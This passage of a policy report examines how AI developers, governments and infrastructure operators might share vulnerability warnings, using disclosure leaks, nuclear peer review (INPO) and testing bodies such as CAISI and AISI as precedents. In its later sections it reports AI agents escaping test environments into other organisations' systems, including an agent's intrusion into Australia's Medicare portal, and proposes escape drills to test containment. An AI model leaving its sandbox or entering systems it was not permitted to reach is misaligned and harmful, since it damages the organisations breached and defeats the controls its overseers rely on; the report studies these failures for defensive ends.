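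Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak. It patched a serious Windows flaw on 13 March 2012, and within days attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised part of the code as his own test data. In May Microsoft expelled the Chinese member firm Hangzhou DPTech for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server. The company had briefed partners on 23 February, attacks multiplied within days, and the patches came out on 2 March. A leak may have helped the later attackers, but the first attackers had been using the flaws since January and must have learned of them elsewhere. Microsoft does not appear to have published a conclusion.

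The same suspicion arose in July 2025 over SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Members had received notices from 24 June, and attackers struck on 7 July, a day before the first patches. They broke into more than 400 organisations. Microsoft later stopped sending sample attack code in advance to members in countries whose laws make companies report flaws to the government. China has required such reports within 48 hours since 2021, so a Chinese member that obeyed the law could pass details of a flaw to people who might exploit it.

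One confirmed leak in about 18 years is a fairly good record for a group of roughly a hundred companies, though leaks are hard to prove. Larger groups would probably do worse. If each member independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year (an invented rate), a group of 100 would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one leak that year, and a group of 2,000 about 86 percent. A list of flaws should go to fewer organisations than a model does, because every Microsoft partner learns about flaws that affect all of Microsoft's customers, while a Daybreak user that searches its own code learns mostly about its own flaws.

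### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2017, a much smaller group kept a much bigger secret. On 1 June, Google's security researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in how modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, could let a malicious program read passwords and other data it should not be able to see, and nearly every computer had at least one of them.

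The companies planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018. But programmers had noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system, and on 2 January the news site The Register worked out much of the story. The companies went public the next day, after 216 days of secrecy. No attacks using the flaws are known to have occurred in that time.

Intel had told large customers and partners about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to the Wall Street Journal. It had not told the US government's cyber response team, which learned of them from news reports. Intel explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. The CERT Coordination Center, which now handles cases for Gold Eagle, also had no warning. Its first public advice was to replace the processors, which it soon had to withdraw. Smaller cloud companies had to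 work out their response from scratch while Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already installing fixes.

An early Microsoft patch also disrupted industrial operators' control-room software from Rockwell Automation and other suppliers, and on 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly. Seven months was enough to write patches but not to test them on industrial systems, partly because many of the people who could have tested them did not know about the flaws. A compact should therefore bring a few industrial suppliers and operators into an embargo early, even if that slightly raises the risk of a leak.

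### When the government keeps a flaw

An authority that learns about a flaw may not want anyone to repair it. The NSA spies on foreign governments partly by breaking into their computers, and unrepaired flaws help it do so. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep secret, under a charter it published in November 2017.

When an agency finds a flaw that is not publicly known, it submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to accept or object to the submitting agency's recommendation on whether to disclose it. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and the CIA. It weighs how many people rely on the product and how likely others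 are to find the flaw against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the product's maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

Hospitals have suffered from a government decision to delay disclosing a software flaw. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post, and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the NSA's attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. The trusts' slow patching contributed to the damage, but they could have had years to patch if the NSA had warned Microsoft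 sooner.

Officials say they disclose most of what they find. In the 2023 financial year they disclosed 39 flaws through the process, but the public report did not give the number they withheld.

This matters for Gold Eagle because the NSA helped to set it up. Researchers who report a flaw want the product's maker to fix it, and would have good reason to avoid the clearinghouse if officials might delay passing on the report so they could exploit the flaw first. It is unclear whether reports to the clearinghouse can enter the equities process. The government could remove the doubt with a public rule that keeps them out.

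The greater risk probably comes from flaws that officials find themselves. Under the June order, the government can use a new model for up to 30 days before its trusted partners can. If the NSA found a flaw in a pump controller during that time, the flaw would be the government's own discovery and the equities process would apply. The charter also has an exception for flaws restricted by agreements with partners, so a badly worded testing agreement could keep a flaw out of the process. A compact could require officials to tell a product's maker within a week about any flaw they find through early access.

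Intelligence officials would object that this gives away useful tools. But a secret flaw is worth less when other countries' models will probably find it within months, and American operators remain exposed while it stays secret.

### The December warning on cryptography

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They named no affected systems and gave no timetable, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). After consulting technology companies, they judged that the threat was not yet immediate or widespread. The accord's signatories repeated that assessment the next day.

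Eight companies backed the government's push for quantum-safe encryption: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes their statement, which urged organisations to adopt the government's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". The standards describe encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's encryption.

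Two days earlier, Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Its unreleased models had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the underlying problems, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Outside cryptographers agreed that a practical attack was still very far off, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

It is unclear whether the agencies meant only these papers. Several AI companies had made disclosures to the government, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, suggested that more remained secret. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote in a post quoted by WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He added that he could not yet give all the details.

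The AI companies knew first, then the government and at least one large internet company. Anthropic had also shown drafts of its own papers to outside cryptographers. No utility or hospital appears to have said it had advance notice. The joint statement included operators in the effort to upgrade infrastructure and promised them more contact with officials, but it did not identify which of their systems were weak.

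The detailed instructions were for national security systems, which handle classified or military information. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told owners of these systems to list where they use cryptography, buy equipment that supports the new standards, and plan to replace hardware that can't support them. The NSA gave priority to the digital signatures that devices use to check whether updates to their built-in software are genuine, because these signatures can be hard to change after purchase. Owners should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

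A power company does not have to follow that advice but could sensibly adopt most of it. A controller bought today may run for 20 years, and an attacker who could forge its maker's signature could install malicious software on it. Coordination was better than in 2018 because this time the agencies knew before the public did. But a small operator that could afford to replace only a few devices still could not tell which to replace first.

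### Thirty days against a yearly shutdown

Suppose an operator gets 30 days of early access to a new model and uses it to find a flaw in its plant on the first day. The plant has just finished its yearly shutdown and can't install a patch until the next one. Before then, an attacker could download a model that finds the same flaw, because AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

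| | Four months behind | Seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | 30 days | 30 days |
| Delay after public release | 120 days | 210 days |
| Time until attackers have a comparable open model | 150 days | 240 days |
| Time until the next shutdown | 365 days | 365 days |
| Exposure | 215 days | 125 days |

The calculation uses 30-day months and measures the delay from the model's public release. It also assumes that a working patch is ready by the shutdown, that attackers find the flaw as soon as they have the open model, and that the operator has no other way to protect the equipment.

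This result assumes bad timing, since the operator has just missed a shutdown. If shutdowns were spread evenly through the year, 34 to 59 percent of plants would still be exposed when the open model arrived. Average exposure across all plants, including those that had already patched, would be about 21 to 63 days.

Other assumptions are too optimistic about the operator's exposure. Criminals might get past a closed model's safeguards on the day of its release, which would leave the plant exposed for 335 days. They could also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, as probably happened with the PHP flaws. A year between shutdowns is fairly short for some industries. Nuclear reactors usually refuel every 18 to 24 months, and some refinery units run for four years or more between major overhauls.

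Longer early access alone would not solve this. To protect the plant that had just missed its shutdown, developers would have to hold back each model for 155 to 245 days. They would be unlikely to agree, and defenders elsewhere could not use the model in the meantime. An operator could do more by installing patches between shutdowns on the few devices that attackers can reach, or by disconnecting those devices from outside networks.

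### Staff and money

Even ordinary patching takes longer than 30 days. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of actively exploited flaws in network-edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access systems, during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. The security company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and 621 days to repair others. Most of this equipment is easier to update than a plant's controllers.

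Small operators are likely to be slower still. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, more than 90 percent of which serve 10,000 people or fewer. In a 2021 survey by the water sector's coordinating council, about 45 percent of utilities spent less than 1 percent of their budget on securing operational technology. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a long-standing lack of money, staff and time for cyber defence across infrastructure organisations more generally.

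OpenAI's $1 billion addresses part of this problem, but it is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a utility can't use it to replace a controller or pay an engineer overtime during a shutdown. OpenAI also offers training and technical help, and its earlier support for water systems after attacks suggests that this can work. Teams used that support to check code and settings and to develop and confirm fixes while the water kept running. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the pilot for water systems and public bodies will last six months, which may be too short to include many utilities' next shutdown.

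Most small utilities would gain little from direct access to a model, because they do not have their controllers' source code and could not repair a flaw if they found one. A compact could instead give early access to equipment makers and to a few contractors shared by many utilities. If a maker could not patch a flaw in time, the contractors could tell utilities which controller was affected and what network traffic to block. That warning would give attackers some information, but far less than the flaw's technical details would. A utility with one IT worker might be able to act on the warning the same day.

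## Can competitors inspect each other: the nuclear record

Sharing warnings still leaves each company to judge its own precautions. In peer review, experienced staff from other companies in the industry inspect those precautions. American nuclear operators have inspected each other since the early 1980s, and their plants now run far more reliably. But these companies hardly competed when the inspections began, and a government regulator could close any of their plants.

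### Why the utilities feared each other's accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there made the same mistake but recovered in time, and nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

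The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Joseph Rees explained the utilities' motives in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after interviewing more than a hundred people. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, a company that ran its reactors well could see that a meltdown at a careless company would turn the public and politicians against all reactors, and that it might lose its own investment as a result. It therefore had good reason to help pay for inspections of the careless company, and to accept inspections itself in return.

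Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. It has 22 members, according to the chapter it wrote for the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). INPO has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from utilities, and a budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues.

### An evaluation from start to finish

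The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, described an inspection in detail in its 2011 report. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities' plants for that one visit. The work took five or six weeks:

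1. The team spent two weeks studying data that the plant had sent in advance.
2. It spent two weeks at the plant, examining operations, maintenance and engineering. It also watched crews deal with a simulated emergency and, where possible, a real start-up or shutdown.
3. Groups within the team spent a week comparing their findings and writing the report.
4. They might then spend another week going over it with INPO's president.

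The plant had to respond with a plan for fixing each problem, and INPO followed up. The inspectors avoided checklists because they did not want staff to focus only on ticking boxes. In 2021, 20 evaluators spent two weeks at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York. Their preliminary findings listed five strengths and two areas for improvement, according to the union branch IBEW Local 97 (2021).

INPO changed its schedule that year. A full team of about 18 to 25 people still conducts periodic reviews, but a smaller team now visits halfway between them. For a plant that is doing well, the smaller team starts with four people. INPO also collects operating data every month, and its staff discuss each plant's results twice a quarter so they can step in before the next visit.

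Each plant gets an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Around 2010, about 40 percent of plants got a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The utilities' chief executives learned the grades at a conference, usually in November. INPO's president took them into a private room, without their staff, and showed them the grade for every site. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot to the others in the room, who knew the business too well to accept a weak excuse but might also offer to lend experts. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.

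Bad grades also make insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own together, covers damage to a plant and the owner's losses when the plant cannot produce power. Claims from the public come under the separate Price-Anderson system. NEIL charges the owners of top-rated plants less. In 2011 its staff could read the ratings only at INPO's office, but INPO now gives it copies of the evaluation reports. INPO membership is legally voluntary but close to compulsory in practice, because a company that left would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight. As of 2011, no company had ever tried.

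INPO's advice can also pay for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO's budget is a little over $1 million a year per American reactor, so preventing one shutdown would cover a reactor's share for more than eight years.

### How INPO and the regulator divide the work

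The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its own rules, its inspectors at every plant and its power to close plants. It checks whether a company complies with the law, while INPO judges the company against standards that often go further. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and its staff can observe some of INPO's evaluations if the utility agrees. The NRC also relies on an independent board, which works with INPO, to accredit the utilities' training programmes. If INPO finds a problem that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility first. If the utility does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it.

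The public can read the NRC's inspection findings but not INPO's grades, and the courts have allowed the NRC to withhold the INPO reports it receives.

The NRC now plans to reduce its inspections, which Nieh has justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections may be reasonable for plants with good records, but they could also weaken INPO, because companies take its criticism more seriously when a regulator might act on the same problem.

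### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO scheduled more inspections, met the company's managers and sent them detailed letters about its concerns, but the problems continued for more than two years. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down. The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the order, though the immediate cause was a report to the NRC that operators were sleeping in the control room.

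INPO had more influence after the plant closed. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart it, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

INPO's private criticism alone had not made the company change. The NRC's order made every week of delay expensive, and the company could no longer ignore what its peers thought. But the NRC could not easily have judged whether the company's top managers were fit to run a nuclear plant, or persuaded the board to replace them. INPO's panel had the standing to do both because its members did the same job as those managers.

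### Performance since 1980

American reactors produce a far larger share of their possible output than they did when INPO began. The US Energy Information Administration publishes their average capacity factor, which is the electricity they generated as a share of what they could have generated at full power all year.

| Year | Average capacity factor |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1985 | 58% |
| 1990 | 66% |
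| 1995 | 77% |
| 2000 | 88% |
| 2010 | 91% |

In 2010 INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission that automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven per reactor per year in the 1980s to none at the average reactor (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). Plant workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. The drop in shutdowns is evidence about safety as well as output. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that most unplanned outages begin with a sudden shutdown, which puts extreme stress on the equipment and so increases the risk of a serious accident.

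Sudden shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from its 2021 level, but admits that this is proving difficult.

No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this record cannot by itself rule out a risk most people would find alarming. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. If the true rate were one meltdown in every 1,500 reactor-years, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate, today's fleet of about 95 reactors would have a meltdown roughly every 16 years.

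### How much credit INPO deserves

INPO's Jeff Place said that "utility teams deserve the bulk of the credit" in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

New owners could be another explanation. Beginning in the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that kept the profits from running them better. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and the mergers that followed to a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly from shorter outages. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) put the increase at 10 percentage points.

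But the average capacity factor had already reached 88 percent in 2000, before most of the sales. If half the reactors improved by 10 points, the industry average would rise by about 5 points, but the actual increase between 1980 and 2010 was 35 points. Some utilities may have improved their plants earlier because they expected competition, so the effect of deregulation could be somewhat larger than 5 points.

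The effect of the sales on safety is less certain. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. Her measures included fires, unplanned emergency shutdowns and serious enforcement action by the NRC. Hausman described her estimates as noisy because these events are rare. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what it identified as problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The sales do not seem to have made reactors more dangerous, as some policymakers had feared, but the evidence that they made them safer is weak.

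INPO's effect is much harder to separate from the NRC's. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives the credit to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants, and to the tougher regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. INPO was working on many of the same problems in the same years, and every utility belonged to it, so there were no American reactors outside INPO to compare with. Camacho describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This makes it plausible that INPO's methods would have these effects, but a model cannot establish what the utilities would have done without INPO.

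I think INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for reliability, because it spread good practices between plants and held executives accountable for poor results. There is much less evidence on whether peer review would have achieved this without the NRC, and Peach Bottom suggests it would have achieved less.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the very high-pressure coolant.

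The acid had probably been corroding the metal for several years. INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams had probably visited more than once while the hole was growing. Their reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily know what they noticed.

The NRC did no better. Its staff had considered ordering the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision. FirstEnergy employees had also given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

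The plant stayed closed for two years. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion, and in 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. In 2012 it replaced the principles with a fuller set developed with the NRC and the industry's international body.

These reforms make another hole in a reactor lid less likely, but they do not fully solve the problem of a plant that looks better than it is. The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and INPO now sends only a small team on every other visit to a plant with good results. INPO's continuous monitoring is supposed to catch a decline in the meantime, but it depends heavily on data that the plant supplies.

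### The World Association of Nuclear Operators before Fukushima

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, to inspect plants and share lessons internationally. INPO runs one of its four regional centres.

Before 2011, WANO aimed to review each plant about every six years. Its teams mainly examined how well people ran the plant, and paid much less attention to whether its design could survive an extreme natural disaster. Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was vulnerable to such a disaster. Its owner, TEPCO, had prepared it for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, but it still had not strengthened the plant's defences on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami about 14 metres high arrived and three reactors melted down.

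Japanese reactors had very few unplanned shutdowns in the years before the Fukushima disaster, so the figures that improved so much in the United States would have given little warning of it. WANO also had no strong regulator to work with in Japan, where the nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

WANO's members agreed later in 2011 to hold reviews about every four years and to extend them to emergency planning, severe accidents, storage of used fuel and some aspects of plant design. In 2012 Japan created an independent regulator, and its utilities set up a national body modelled on INPO.

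Peer reviewers can easily miss the same problems as the company they inspect. AI agents from several developers got out of tests and into other organisations' systems in 2026. If those developers had inspected each other a year earlier, they might have seen nothing wrong with test controls that resembled their own.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Five conditions helped INPO work. This is how far they seem to apply to frontier AI developers and to infrastructure operators:

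| Condition | US nuclear utilities | AI developers | Infrastructure operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 22 members | About five at the frontier | From a few large banks to about 50,000 community water systems |
| Similar plants | A small number of known reactor designs | Similar methods, but models change within months | Often similar within a sector, with different equipment at each site |
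| Little competition | Mostly local monopolies in 1979 | Direct rivals for customers and staff | Little in water and electricity networks, more among banks and hospitals |
| Shared ruin | One accident can stop construction everywhere | Partly: new laws would affect all, but customers can switch to a rival | Weak: one water company's failure seldom hurts another |
| Strong regulator | The NRC can close a plant | No permanent federal regulator | Strong for banks, weaker for water |

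Agreement is easier among a few firms, but five AI developers may be too few for neutral inspections. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short visits in 2025, and it could usually choose people whose employers had nothing to gain from the result. But each AI developer would face inspectors from its closest rivals. These inspectors might be too harsh because they wanted a competitor to fail, or too lenient because that competitor would soon inspect their own companies.

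The lack of competition between nuclear utilities is probably the hardest condition to reproduce among AI developers. In 1979 a utility in Ohio could not take customers from a plant in California, however much it learned about the plant. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival AI developer could bring back very valuable ideas. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator raised similar worries about trade secrets with the oil spill commission, which noted that oil companies would also want assurances about antitrust law.

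But INPO survived when some of its members began to compete after deregulation. By then, they had trusted each other for nearly twenty years. Members are not allowed to use what they learn through INPO to gain a competitive advantage, and they do not share data about power markets. AI developers would have to start with these rules but without that trust.

AI developers also fear that one company's accident could ruin the others, but less than nuclear operators do. Australia is planning rules for every developer after OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal, but no accident at one developer has yet closed a rival's business. Safety work also may not pay for itself as it does at a nuclear plant, where the precautions that prevent accidents often prevent lost output too. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose sales.

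Developers also lack a regulator like the NRC. In August, ARI counted three states with laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, but if a developer ignored a peer reviewer's advice, the reviewer would have no federal regulator with clear powers to turn to. The FRONTIER Act or ARI's plan could provide one, but Congress has not passed either.

Even in nuclear power, companies that did not live through the original accident are less afraid of each other's mistakes. Of nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to a system built around larger reactors. Camacho suggests that insurers may put pressure on the start-ups, because insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor.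 An AI body would have the same difficulty with new developers, and without an equivalent of NEIL it would have less to offer them or threaten them with.

Some operators meet the conditions better than developers do. Electricity transmission companies already have a peer review body, the North American Transmission Forum, which works with INPO on the reliability of nuclear plants' power supplies. Water companies rarely compete, so engineers from a large one could review how a small one isolates its controllers and prepares for urgent patches. Most small companies could not review a large one in return, so somebody else would have to pay for the visits.

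### An AI version, and the objections to it

The best-known American proposals of 2026 borrow more from other industries than from INPO. Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the one that oversees securities brokers, while Anthropic's proposal draws on aviation and ARI's on bank supervision. All three rely mainly on professional testers or examiners. Hassabis's body is the most like INPO because the industry would pay for most of it, but it would mainly test models, whereas INPO mostly examines how a company operates.

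Developers have tried something closer to peer review once, in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for bad behaviour, such as helping with misuse or flattering the user, and published the results. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's tests. The exercise showed that two rivals can cooperate and criticise each other in public. But neither company sent inspectors into the other's offices, so the exercise could not have revealed weak controls on internal tests. In the same period, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of use and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

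A more ambitious version could begin with the precautions that matter most to operators: how a developer isolates its agents during tests, how quickly it notices an escape, and how it warns the organisation affected. Much as INPO's teams watch crews in a simulator, inspectors could run a drill in which a harmless agent tries to leave its test environment, and time how long staff take to notice it and reach the right person at a utility. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare intrusion, so such a drill might well have exposed the problem. Inspectors would not need to see how the developer trains its models, so its most valuable secrets would be protected.

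Operators could also supply some of the inspectors. An engineer from a power company doesn't compete with AI developers for customers and knows what a stray AI agent could do to a control system. Most operators don't know enough about AI to run the whole inspection, so a permanent staff would have to do much of the work. INPO pays salaries that match the industry's to attract its permanent staff, and an AI body would have to compete with some of the best-paid technical jobs.

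The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and questioned whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. Both objections would also apply to an inspection body for AI developers. With only five developers paying, each would have more influence over the body's budget than a nuclear utility has over INPO's. Public money or a fixed levy could reduce that influence.

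Secrecy is a harder problem. Staff talk more frankly when their words stay private, but operators need to know which developers have serious weaknesses. An AI body could give its grades to a few representatives of the operators' information-sharing centres, as INPO gives its reports to NEIL. The representatives could warn the centres' members about a badly run developer without publishing the details. Developers would probably resist because they could lose customers over a bad grade, but that risk would also give them a reason to improve.

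A visit every two years would be far too infrequent for models that change every few months, but monthly data like INPO's could partly make up for this. A developer could report every attempted escape to the inspectors each month, and a sudden rise could trigger an early visit.

An AI body could also become a substitute for regulation. The oil spill commission recommended an industry safety institute alongside stronger government oversight, and insisted that the institute stay independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group. AI developers could likewise place peer review under a trade association that lobbies against new laws. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, and an AI body would need the same rule from the start.

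## Can outsiders check developers and operators

Rival developers may not judge each other fairly, so a compact would also need checkers from outside the industry. Outsiders can already test much of what a model can do, but they have only begun to examine developers' internal controls. For years, banks have used two schemes for checking operators, and other sectors could adapt both.

### Three claims that need different checks

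| Claim | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| The model can or cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a pump controller | The model itself, including a version with reduced safeguards, plus computing time and test questions that the developer has not seen |
| The developer's safeguards and internal controls work | The model as customers use it, models that only staff use, activity logs, incident records, and interviews with staff |
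| The operator has repaired or isolated its systems | A list of its equipment and software versions, a map of its networks, and permission to try to break in |

A good result on one claim is weak evidence for the others. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, so those models could have passed every safeguard test without revealing the danger. Similarly, a developer's controls, even if excellent, cannot fix a water company's old equipment.

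A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be dangerous. Suppose it breaks into a particular controller in 1 percent of attempts. If attempts are independent, a tester who made 30 would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who made 300 would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. It later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities and added three more companies in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes four features:

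- CAISI tests models before release. The 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May included some of models that were still unreleased.
- It can test them again after release, when developers may have changed them.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which show what a criminal could do after getting around a model's refusals.
- Testing can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join in. They could then use secret knowledge of real threats.

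Testers also need questions that a model has not already seen. In October CAISI's partner Scale AI published a test with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale's policy head told FedScoop that the company held back the data because models learn to do well on widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

Developers, for their part, worry that testers will leak their secrets. In March, CAISI began working on this problem with the non-profit OpenMined (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). OpenMined's software lets a tester run questions on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. So far, developers and testers have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

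CAISI has little power if a developer refuses to cooperate. The Next Web points out that companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and that CAISI cannot demand a model or block its release.

CAISI is also short of money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that it receives $10 million a year. The Next Web put its staff at fewer than 200, but $10 million would pay 200 people only $50,000 each and leave nothing for computing. Either CAISI has far fewer than 200 staff or another part of government pays many of them.

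By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its first director of 2026 had lasted only days and its second a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent institute, was running it temporarily. The center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

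Former officials told AP that the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. This arrangement could bring the center more money and influence, but critics feared that officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to Cairncross, who has since lost his post.

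The center still publishes some guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Guidance helps other testers do better work, but a hospital choosing between two models needs the test results. A compact could require the center to give the operators' information-sharing centres a short summary of each test while keeping the details secret.

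### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, under a slightly different name, as part of the government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it gets access to models before release but depends on developers' consent. As of early December 2026, it appears to have no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. But its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, and it still publishes results.

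On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A testing body therefore needs money to replace its tests constantly, because a test that every model passes can't be used to tell which model is more dangerous.

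AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the models could probably do more. However, the simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their normal safeguards. The findings are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of what would happen at a well-defended bank. They are weaker still as evidence about a power station, since the network imitated a research company's IT.

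Because AISI is open, operators can learn that the danger has grown. They would still need someone to tell them how to respond, for example which connections to close first.

### AI Assurance Levels

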